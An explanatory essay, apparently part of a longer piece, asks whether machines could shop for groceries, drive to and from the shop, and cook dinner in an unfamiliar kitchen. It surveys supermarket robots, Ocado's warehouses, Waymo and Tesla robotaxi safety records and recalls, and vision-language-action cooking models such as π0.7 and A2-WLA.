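A robot in a shop has to reach a carton before it can read the back of it. *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at most of the shopping trip. A team at the Toyota Research Institute built a wheeled robot with two arms and sent it into a real, unmodified grocery store with random lists of 20 items, chosen from about 1,000.

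Before the tests, the team moved cameras through the store to build a three-dimensional map and recorded where each product stood. Their software also assigned each product in advance to one of five kinds of grasp, such as gripping a handle or applying suction to a flat side. The robot had a two-fingered gripper on one arm and a suction cup on the other. At the start of a run, it located itself on the map and planned a short route past everything on the list. At each stop, it looked for the product by comparing what it saw with a database of pictures from the internet, then worked out exactly where to place the gripper or cup for the assigned grasp. After pulling an item off the shelf, it checked the force at its wrist, along with the position of its fingers or the air pressure in the cup, to tell whether it was holding anything.

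The team ran six week-long field tests over 18 months. In the last, the robot completed 35.7% of its runs. A completed run meant visiting all 20 places, trying to pick the items and driving back, whether or not the basket was full. The robot retrieved 28.9% of the items on its lists, up from 8.9% in the previous test, though some of the missing items may have been out of stock. It took just under two minutes per item, down from six at the start.

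Those results cover only the easier part of a supermarket's stock. The researchers excluded fresh produce, anything in a fridge, anything in glass and anything heavier than 4.5 kg. Our couple need tomatoes, chicken and perhaps a jar of sauce, all of which the robot would have had to leave behind. The trials date from before 2024, and a robot built today might do considerably better. But the robot did much better in a mock-up shop than in the real one, where customers put things back in odd places and staff kept changing the layout, so newer results from mock-ups may also overstate how well a robot would do in a real shop.

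The robot also worked at night, when the store was closed, so it had no shoppers to avoid. During opening hours, a machine has to predict where people will step, wait without blocking the aisle, and keep an arm that can lift 10 kg away from a child reaching for the same shelf. Under the dinner rules, the shop is also new to the machine, so it could not bring a map with every product marked and would have to follow the signs or ask the staff.

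Soft and piled goods are hard for robots to pick up because they move or change shape when the gripper touches them. A bag of fruit has no fixed shape, and its contents slide and bruise, as MIT Technology Review's *Robotic Grocers Have Learned How to Handle Your Vegetables* (2017) explained. Wet packaging slips, and a suction cup leaks on netting or crumpled plastic. Neighbouring goods also get in the way. *In the Wild Ungraspable Object Picking with Bimanual Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2024) tested a robot that holds awkward groceries between its two arms. It succeeded in 90.2% of 102 trials when the item stood alone, but in only 66.7% when other products crowded it, and in 33.3% when it did not first push those products aside. These figures slightly overstate the robot's success, since the researchers discarded trials in which another part of the system failed, for instance by not detecting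 the item.

More recent work in shops has concentrated on filling shelves. The robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) attempted 70 restocking tasks with about ten objects each. It handled over 98% of the objects correctly and completed over 87% of the tasks. It relied on printed markers to find its position, and a person had to step in during one task when it lost sight of a marker. All its picking failures came from misidentifying products for which the team had not trained a separate recognition model. Training a model for each product would be hard in a supermarket, which sells tens of thousands of products and changes them constantly. This is a small example of the problem with building one model per task.

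The supermarket chain Føtex has been training humanoid robots to restock shelves near Copenhagen since June 2026. For now, people guide every movement and the robots work more slowly than the staff, according to Africanews' *Denmark tests humanoid robots in supermarkets to help to ease staff workload* (2026). The developers want the robots to work independently by early 2027, mainly at night. Danish law would have to change before they could operate autonomously among shoppers. According to UA.News' *Supermarkets in Denmark Are Testing Humanoid Robots to Stock Shelves*, Føtex's chief operating officer thinks robots could take up to five years to reach every store. In ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), DYNA Robotics claims that its new robot already stocks shelves and chops vegetables without human help, but the company gave no success rates.

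None of these trials included a checkout. Bajracharya and colleagues' robot finished when it brought its basket back to the starting point. A robot customer would have to turn each packet until a scanner found the barcode, weigh the loose tomatoes, pay, and put the tomatoes in the bag last. It could skip most of these steps if the shop automatically charged a card for whatever it took. Nobody has an equally simple way to avoid having to judge freshness. A camera can read a date and see a brown spot, but a shopper also presses an avocado and has some idea of how soft it should be for that night's dinner.

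### Buildings designed for the machine

Robots already handle a lot of food in warehouses. The British company Ocado sells groceries online and sells its technology to other retailers. In its automated warehouses, wheeled robots travel over a grid of stacked crates and bring goods to a fixed station, where a robotic arm can pick them. The arm doesn't have to move through a shop or search shelves. It works under constant light, the software tracks what is in every crate, and the company can send anything the arm can't manage to a person.

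Even there, progress has taken years. In 2017, people still picked every item because no robot could handle the variety among 48,000 products, according to MIT Technology Review. Robots picked 30% of the volume at Ocado's Luton warehouse at the end of the company's 2024 financial year (Ocado Group, 2025), and about 40% by the middle of 2025 (Ocado Group, *Half Year Results 2025*, 2025). A year later, 14 of the 23 warehouses using Ocado's system had picking arms (Ocado Group, *Half Year Results 2026*, 2026).

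People still do much of the work. Ocado Group's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that the company's British operation picked 268 items per hour of labour, 12% more than a year earlier. At that rate, a basket of 44 items takes about ten minutes of labour, not counting delivery. The service is dependable. One warehouse, in Madrid, has a "perfect order" rate of 97%, which presumably means that nearly all its orders arrive complete and correct. Bajracharya and colleagues' robot fell far short of that rate, but the comparison is hardly fair because the Madrid figure comes from people and machines working together in a building designed for them.

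An automated warehouse is profitable only if enough people order from it. The American chain Kroger and the Canadian chain Sobeys closed some of their Ocado warehouses because they were underused.

### Whether delivery counts

The couple can have the right food delivered without any machine entering a shop. Ocado's system can fill orders at an hour's notice, so an order at 4 p.m. could arrive in time to cook. A person who orders groceries and cooks them has made dinner by any normal standard, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

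Grocery delivery often still relies on people, whose work the customer doesn't see. In many American shops, employees and couriers walk the aisles filling online orders. Nick de la Vega, Ocado's chief revenue officer, described visiting stores with so many of them that he could not pick out the ordinary shoppers, though he has an interest in saying so because he sells automation to those stores. When an agent orders chicken thighs from such a shop, it plans and places the order, but a person finds the thighs, judges whether they are fresh and packs them.

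The fairest way to score delivery is to pass it as a way of getting ingredients, provided they are correct and on time, but fail it on the shopping part of the dinner task, because the machine never goes to the shop. A household has no reason to ask for more than the right ingredients on time. If a fully automated warehouse filled the order and a driverless van delivered it, no person would have done the work, and the food would have been supplied autonomously. That system would still depend on a purpose-built warehouse, so it would not show that a machine can shop where people do.

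Delivery also requires the machine to check for substitutions when the food arrives. If the picker has replaced the oat cream with a lactose-free one, the machine has to read the label before using it, and at half past six there may be no time for a second order.

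## Driving to the shop and back

Driving is the stage of the dinner task where task-specific systems have come furthest, since cars already carry paying customers around several cities with nobody at the wheel. These cars can only drive, and only within an operating domain, meaning the places, times and conditions that their makers designed them for or a regulator has approved.

### From sensors to steering

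Suppose a driverless car is leaving the supermarket with the couple's bags in the boot. A van has stopped in its lane, and a cyclist is coming up behind the van. In the traditional design, several separate pieces of software deal with this in turn.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, radar measures speed and works well in fog, and lidar times pulses of laser light to measure the shape and distance of objects by day or night. Each car works out where it is by matching its sensor data to a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Somebody has to make that map before the service can open in a district, and roadworks can make it out of date overnight.

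Next, trained networks pick out the van and the cyclist and estimate the speed and direction of each. Then the software predicts what each might do over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might stop, so the software assigns a probability to both outcomes. A planning program compares many paths the car could take, scoring them for risk, legality and progress. Here it would probably let the cyclist go first and pass the van once the oncoming lane is clear. Finally, a control program turns the chosen path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats several times a second.

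Waymo's recalls show that any of these steps can fail. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists one recall over how the cars detected and responded to poles, and another over how they predicted the movement of a towed vehicle. In April 2026, a car that came to a flooded road had more trouble with planning than with detection. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that cars running the same software could slow down for standing water but still fail to stop.

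If a sensor breaks or the planner finds no safe path, the car has to stop itself safely, usually by pulling over, but this can also go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then started to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

### One model in place of several parts

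Splitting up the driving task lets engineers test each part and find the one that failed. But each part passes only a summary to the next. A detector that reduces a pedestrian to a box with a speed may leave out that he is looking at his phone.

Newer designs replace several of the parts with one large model. Engineers train it on many hours of driving to turn camera images into a path, or directly into steering and braking. Because they train it as a whole, the model can keep any detail that proves useful. Tesla moved its driving software to this approach in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its business on it. Such a system depends less on hand-written rules and detailed maps, which should make it easier to use in a new town. But its mistakes are harder to trace, and it may learn human drivers' bad habits along with their good ones. Many designs therefore combine a large model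 that proposes a path with separate software that checks the path for collisions.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company claimed 500,000 paid rides a week in March, ten times as many as in May 2024, with a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips. Waymo provided 1.53 million rides there in September, but nearly half the miles it drove in the state that quarter were without a rider (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

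By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates over that distance beside an estimate for human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

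The intervals are roughly calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 183 and 80) and don't include any uncertainty in the human rate. The top row has the widest interval because it has so few crashes.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, on the same kinds of road. Waymo's researchers took the human figures from police reports and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of fault, so a crash counts against Waymo even if another driver caused it. In November 2026, for example, a speeding driver in Phoenix hit a Waymo standing at a junction, and three people went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

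Waymo has an interest in the result, but it takes its crashes from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. Earlier versions of the analysis passed peer review. The weakest point is probably the injury rate for human drivers, because people don't report every crash to the police. The researchers raised that rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

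The human group also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate the same way. Old cars seem to explain little of the gap. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. The crash comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and it leaves out freeways and snow.

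Deaths are too rare for the data to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault.

This is unusually good evidence for the dinner task, because 271.3 million miles equals 34 million round trips to a shop four miles from the house. At Waymo's rate, a household that made the trip every day would be in an injury crash about once in 500 years, compared with about once in 90 years for human drivers. With Waymo, a serious injury crash would happen about once in 11 million trips.

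### Floods, school buses and roadworks

A car can have a low crash rate and still drive badly, because a stationary car rarely hits anyone. Most of Waymo's publicised failures in 2025 and 2026 injured nobody, so they barely affect the figures above.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. It had already sent the whole fleet a software fix by 17 November. A year later the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was sent (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

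The flooded road led to a recall of 3,791 cars in May. On the day of the incident, Waymo made the operating domain smaller as an interim measure by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps. That is sensible for a taxi company, but a person who meets a flooded road on the way home with the shopping looks for another way round.

Freeways have been harder to fix. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). By May 2026, its cars had driven past closure signs into roadworks more than a dozen times in California and Arizona. One couple told reporters that their car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled nearly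 3,900 cars in June, changed the software and resumed the rides at the end of July.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed stretch of Route 101. The next day, another tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It still tests cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

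Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and the couple could reach a supermarket ten minutes away on ordinary streets. But roadworks are among the most common surprises on any road. A company with hundreds of millions of miles of driving experience tried to fix this problem and had it again within about three months of resuming.

### Tesla and Apollo Go

Tesla relies on cameras without lidar. It started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and early in 2026 it began giving some rides with only passengers aboard. A second Tesla may have been following at that time, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, though nobody confirmed why. In August, after slow progress, the Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*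 (Bonk, 2026).

Tesla announced in September that its cars had driven more than a million miles with no human monitor inside, up from 380,000 in late July (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo drives more than four million miles in a week. A million miles is too few to say much about safety, because human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles. An average driver would most likely drive a million miles without one.

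The Austin service also closed at night. In October, Tesla moved closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk explained that the company was working on not running over pets, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Tesla has since brought its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to Dallas as well as Austin. *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), on the enthusiasts' site Teslarati, reports that Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use and aims to deliver the first in December.

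In China, the internet company Baidu runs a large ride service called Apollo Go. Baidu reported about 3.1 million rides with nobody at the wheel in the third quarter of 2025, in the same range as Waymo at the time. Its remote operators can take over the steering in an emergency, so some of its human help is true teleoperation. Baidu has published far less about its crashes than Waymo has. In August 2025, one of its cars fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger, who escaped unhurt.

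### Help from a distance

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on automated driving until 2022, argued in 2025 that robotaxi companies had moved the driver out of passengers' sight rather than really removing them. If he is right, robotaxis are like the robots in videos where somebody off camera holds the controls.

When a Waymo car meets a situation it cannot interpret, such as a lane half blocked by cones, it sends pictures to a remote worker, who might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a way round. The car still does the driving, including braking for anyone who steps into the road in the meantime.

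Remote staff could hardly prevent most crashes. At 30 miles an hour a car travels more than 13 metres in a second, so it would reach a child in the road before somebody in an office had understood the picture. The low crash rate must therefore come mainly from the car's own driving. Remote staff help most when a car is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed, because they then have time to think.

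Helping the cars takes far less human work than driving them would. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which the remote team helped a car, or about four for every 100 rides. That averages 73 an hour. If each took one person three minutes, fewer than four people would be busy on average, while the fleet drove a total of about 15,000 miles every hour. Waymo must employ more people than that to cover busy periods, and others to fetch stranded cars. San Francisco's police and firefighters also occasionally have to deal with stuck cars.

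Karpathy's objection is stronger under the dinner test's strict rules, since each assisted stop would count as an intervention. At 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles, an eight-mile round trip has about a 4% chance of needing one. A household that shopped every evening would have about 14 trips with an assisted stop each year, most of the 18 failures that a 95% success rate allows.

A family waiting for dinner would barely notice most of these stops, and it would be unreasonable to call the evening a failure because someone confirmed remotely that a lane was closed. But calling the trip unaided would be misleading, so the judge could report two scores, one with remote assistance and one without it.

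Another weakness of remote assistance, hidden by averages, is that many cars may need help at once for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars shut down in the streets. A remote team large enough for a normal evening can be much too small when all the traffic lights go out.

### Missed dates and a working service

Forecasts about driverless cars have a poor record. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these predictions came true on time.

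The work was also very expensive. Google began its project, which became Waymo, in 2009. Waymo didn't offer the general public rides without a safety driver until 2020, and then only in some suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and very little snow. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round in 2024. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

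Sceptics can fairly point out that all this effort went into a single task, and that driving is unusually well suited to automation. Roads have painted lanes and written rules, and the car's only physical job is to move without touching anything. Since self-driving took well over a decade to develop, a machine that can handle raw chicken may also take a long time.

Driverless cars did eventually work within an operating domain, though much later than forecasters had predicted. In a 2004 race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, the best entrant covered about seven miles of a roughly 150-mile course. Twenty years later, cars were carrying paying passengers through San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. The service then grew from 50,000 rides a week to 500,000 in under two years.

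The domain still excludes most of the world's roads. If the friend's house is in a snowy village, the couple's machine can't call a driverless taxi, however well Waymo's cars drive in Phoenix.

### From the kerb to the kitchen

Even inside the domain, a driverless car does only the middle of the trip. At the supermarket, somebody has to push the trolley across the car park, find the right car, open the boot and lift the bags in. At the house, somebody has to unload the bags before the taxi leaves for its next passenger, then carry them up the steps and through the front door.

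These jobs are easy for most adults but awkward for robots. A robot on wheels is stable and can carry a lot, but a single step may stop it. A robot with legs can climb, but a heavy bag swings as it moves and may block its view of its feet. At the front door, the robot has to use a key or a code, then push the door open and hold it while carrying the shopping through. Robotaxis have trouble with doors too. In Atlanta in early 2026, Waymo was paying delivery couriers to shut car doors that passengers had left open.

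Several companies have automated part of the delivery. Starship's six-wheeled robots carry small orders along the pavement, then wait outside until the customer unlocks the lid with a phone. In Phoenix, the delivery company DoorDash has used Waymo's cars since 2025, and customers come out to take their shopping from the boot. Drones can lower a light package into a garden, but the ingredients for a dinner for four, including a bottle of oil, could easily be too heavy.

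In 2019, Ford demonstrated a more complete system, in which a two-legged robot called Digit, made by Agility Robotics, unfolded itself from the back of a van and carried a parcel to the front door. Ford never turned the demonstration into a regular delivery service, and Digit's later commercial use has been in warehouses and factories.

Progress here may be slow as much because there is little money in it as because it is difficult. Delivery customers will walk to the kerb and carry their own bags for nothing, so a company gains little by building a robot to do it. A taxi driver's pay, by contrast, is a large part of the cost of running a taxi. Engineers have therefore put far more effort into the eight miles of road than into the last ten metres.

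The couple's machine still has to cover those ten metres. Wherever it gets the car from, it also needs a body that can lift a bag, climb the steps, open an unfamiliar door and, once inside, open the cupboards.

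## Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose the couple's machine is indoors by half past five, with chicken, mushrooms, oat cream and rice on the worktop and two hours until dinner. Machines already cook large amounts of food, but nearly all of them work in restaurants and factories where people have arranged everything around them.

### Machines built only to cook

The Xinchushi X7, a Chinese wok robot, can cook chilli fried pork in just over two minutes. According to China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026), its 12-kilowatt heater brings a large iron wok to 300°C in 15 seconds and keeps it within 1°C of the target. To add a dish, the company's chefs specify when each ingredient goes in, how much seasoning to use and how the heat should change. The company stores these recipes online, so every branch of a restaurant chain can download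 the same one. It says its robots now work in more than 300 Chinese cities. A visitor to its showroom told the newspaper that he could hardly tell the robot's beef from a chef's.

Other cooking machines share the work with people in much the same way. An automatic pot such as the Thermomix weighs, chops, stirs and heats food in one bowl, and a screen shows its owner what to add next. Fryer robots lower baskets into hot oil and lift them out on time. Assembly robots put measured portions into bowls or trays.

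| Machine | Fixed in advance | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Wok robot | Wok, heater, recipe, amounts of oil and seasoning | Buys, cuts and loads the ingredients, and oversees several machines |
| Automatic pot | Bowl, blade, heater, step-by-step recipe | Peels the vegetables, adds each ingredient and serves |
| Fryer robot | Position of the fryer, size of the basket, cooking time | Supplies the food, changes the oil and packs the orders |
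| Assembly robot | Position of the trays, portion size, order of ingredients | Prepares the ingredients, refills the containers and clears blockages |

These machines are dependable largely because so much is fixed. The X7 always heats the same wok, so its software never has to recognise a frying pan or work out how hot "6" is on an unfamiliar hob. The test rules don't forbid the couple's machine from bringing an automatic pot in the car, and the pot would probably control the heat better than most people. But the couple's machine would still have to slice the mushrooms, handle the raw chicken and wash up.

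A machine can have hands and still be inflexible. In 2015 the British company Moley Robotics demonstrated a pair of robotic hands that made crab bisque by replaying a chef's recorded movements. This method works only if every pan and ingredient is where it was during the recording. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot has to choose its movements based on what it sees.

### From pictures to movements

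Many robots of this kind use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which engineers make by training a model of images and text to output robot movements as well. The original model has learned from internet data what a colander looks like, so engineers don't have to teach it that with robot recordings.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that Chelsea Finn helped to found. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Most belong to a model of images and text, and 860 million belong to an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. If the robot is peeling a carrot, the model works in a loop:

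1. It receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with up to six earlier frames from each camera and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It also receives an instruction, such as "peel vegetables", and the current part of the job, such as "pick up the peeler". Either a person or a second, high-level model supplies the parts.
3. The action expert produces a sequence of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
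4. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands.
5. The cameras supply new pictures, and the model produces a new sequence to replace the rest of the old one.

The model plans one second of movement at a time to keep the motion smooth, and replaces the plan after a fraction of a second so that the robot can respond if the carrot rolls away. The arm keeps moving while the model calculates, so Ai and colleagues trained the model with artificial delays of up to 240 milliseconds to teach it to join each new plan to the movement already under way.

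The model's training data includes demonstrations, videos of people and recordings of earlier robots, some of which made mistakes. Training on clumsy recordings would normally make the model clumsier, so Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, the model kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings with these labels, whereas adding them unlabelled could make it worse.

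### Turning noise into a movement

A demonstration gives the model thousands of examples of what the cameras recorded and how the person moved the robot next. The simplest way to learn from them would be to predict the average movement, but if half the demonstrators reach round the left of a saucepan and half round the right, the average movement goes straight into the saucepan.

Flow matching avoids this by teaching a network to turn random noise into one plausible movement. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, uses it in a policy called A2-WLA. In simplified form, the method consists of a blend and a loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

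A_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε

L = E ‖v(A_τ, τ, o) − (ε − A)‖²

The first line blends a demonstrated movement A with random noise ε, where τ is the proportion of noise. The second measures the error when the network v uses the blend, τ and the observations o to predict the difference between the noise and the movement.

The observations include the images, the instruction and the joint positions. E stands for the average over many demonstrations, samples of noise and values of τ.

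For example, if the demonstrator turned a joint by 10 degrees, the random noise is 2 and τ is one half, then the blend is 6 and the difference between noise and movement is 2 − 10 = −8. The network receives the blend, τ and the observations, and has to predict −8. The software can recover the demonstrated movement from a correct prediction, since 6 − ½ × (−8) = 10.

A real sequence contains many more numbers. In one configuration, A2-WLA predicts 50 steps of 23 numbers each, or 1,150 in all. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to blend in, so the software starts with pure noise (τ = 1) and removes it in stages, running the network at each stage to get a new prediction. π0.7 uses five stages and A2-WLA uses ten. Different samples of noise may lead to a path round the left or right of the saucepan, but they should not lead to the average of the two.

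The loss measures only how closely a movement resembles the demonstrator's. A gripper that closes a centimetre short of the peeler might add very little to the loss, but the robot would fail to pick the peeler up. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a policy attempts a task repeatedly and learns from the results. Physical Intelligence used it to train specialised versions of an earlier model for jobs such as making espresso, then added recordings of those models' attempts to π0.7's training data.

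### Predicting the next few seconds

A world action model is a policy trained to predict future video together with the robot's movements. To predict what happens when an arm tilts a pan, the model has to learn something about how sauce slides. It can learn some of this from ordinary videos of people cooking, which contain no robot commands. But generating video takes a lot of computing, and a convincing video of cream being poured may still show it landing in the wrong place.

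Other designs use prediction more sparingly. A2-WLA predicts a compressed description of the coming scene instead of full pictures. Its average success on 12 real tasks was 47.1% with this prediction and 39.6% without it, though with 240 trials of each version, the difference could be due to chance. π0.7 can use a separate model to generate an image of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. An image of a gripper holding a fridge handle, for example, shows details that the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out.

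### What cooking adds

Folding laundry, a popular test for these policies, is fairly forgiving because a robot can shake out a badly folded shirt and start again. When cooking, it can undo fewer of its mistakes, and it has to judge things that cameras show poorly.

Cutting a carrot takes much more force than cutting a mushroom, and people adjust their grip and pressure by feel. π0.7's inputs include camera images and joint positions but no touch readings from its fingertips, so it has to estimate force from the images and how far its fingers have closed. It outputs target positions, and a simple controller pushes each joint harder the further it is from its target. To press a knife through a carrot, the policy may therefore have to set a target below the chopping board. Every arm in Ai and colleagues' tests also had a two-fingered gripper, and a knife held between two fingers can twist when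 the blade meets something hard.

Liquids keep moving after the robot stops, so it has to start tipping the carton of oat cream upright slightly early. Clear oil is hard to see in a shiny pan. A kitchen scale would help with both problems, if the friend has one.

The same setting may produce a gentle simmer on one hob and burnt onions on another, so the machine has to learn how hot each hob runs from bubbling, smoke and time. Chicken can look done when it isn't. A machine could be more careful than many people by using a probe thermometer and waiting until the thickest part reaches about 74°C, but it would need to push the probe into the right place.

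Food also changes while the robot is deciding what to do. Garlic in hot oil can burn in under a minute, so a robot that takes half a minute to pick up the spatula may not get a second attempt. Practice is also expensive because it uses up ingredients. A robot can practice folding on the same shirt a thousand times, but it needs a new carrot each time it practices peeling.

Contamination is even harder for the cameras to detect. A gripper that has held raw chicken may look clean, and so may the board on which the owner made hummus. The machine needs to keep track of what has touched what and use that record to decide what to wash. A policy trained on demonstrations might wash visibly dirty boards but skip the hummus board.

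Finally, the dishes have to be ready together. For dinner at 7:30, the chicken might go on at 6:50 and the rice at 7:00, with extra time for the oat cream to thicken. The machine has to finish its chopping before then, so the schedule must allow for how slowly it chops. π0.7's visual history covers only about six seconds, so its high-level model, or some other planner, would have to track how long the rice has been cooking.

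### Kitchen jobs on real robots

Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model, π0.5, in homes absent from its training data. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms, for example by putting dishes in a sink. This tested whether a policy could use its skills in an unfamiliar room, but it covered the chores around cooking more than cooking itself.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 sets of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each set had three to six steps, such as rearranging objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 did. But the score measures how many individual instructions it followed, not how many sets it completed. The sets were also much shorter than the cooking stage of the 60-step dinner, which has 25 steps.

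After training on examples of each task, the model sliced a courgette, peeled cucumbers and carrots, made a peanut butter sandwich and operated an espresso machine about as well as versions that engineers had trained further for each one. It also did a few short tasks for which the company had collected no robot recordings, including scooping rice into a rice cooker and pressing the plunger of a cafetière.

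The robot had more trouble with longer tasks that were new to it. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and finished only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the job, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), a Brazilian report that draws partly on TechCrunch, puts its success rate at 5% without instructions and 95% with human guidance. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, blamed some failures on the people instructing the robot.

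Under the dinner rules, that coaching would count as intervention. The company then trained the high-level model on recordings of the coach's instructions, and the robot did the job by itself about as well as it had with the coach. Teaching a robot this way is easier than steering its arms through dozens of demonstrations. A family might well be happy to talk a new robot through using their air fryer a few times, but the couple would fail the test if they did so in the friend's house.

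The novelty of the air fryer task is also disputed. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection, and called them quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public recordings an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato. This weakens the claim that the model combined unrelated skills to do the task. It matters less to someone who wants dinner, since most kitchen jobs will resemble something in a large enough collection. It would be more useful for that person to know how the robot copes with ten air fryers it has never seen, each with a different drawer and buttons.

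Another experiment by Ai and colleagues offers some evidence on whether robots fail because of their bodies or their intelligence. They had π0.7 fold shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, using those arms for this task for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Some of the failures were therefore probably due to awkward arms or the difficulty of controlling them, and a better policy alone might not prevent them.

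Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) invited other companies to adapt its latest models to their own robots. Early partners included CloudChef and Chef Robotics, which both automate food preparation. Partners usually recorded demonstrations, trained the model, tested it and used the failures, such as an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop, to decide what to record next. This suggests that commercial kitchen work still needed extra training for each job. Most of these robots relied on remote computers to run the model, and some had network problems, which could be serious if a robot were cooking with hot oil.

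A2-WLA reports fuller counts of its trials. It compares its model with π0.5 on 12 tabletop tasks, each tested 20 times. Only two were kitchen tasks, but several others need similar skills.

| Task | π0.5 | A2-WLA |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food waste, including pouring | 2/20 | 16/20 |
| Preparing a cucumber with a knife | 10/20 | 13/20 |
| Pushing back a keyboard around obstacles | 6/20 | 17/20 |
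| Unpacking a parcel | 1/20 | 5/20 |
| Fetching medicine and putting it back | 0/20 | 4/20 |
| All 12 tasks | 64/240 (26.67%) | 139/240 (57.92%) |

The overall gap is far too wide to be luck. The cucumber result is less certain, because 13 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, a range that includes π0.5's result of ten successes. π0.5 was also more than a year old by then, and A2-WLA's best version had some preliminary training on all 12 tasks together.

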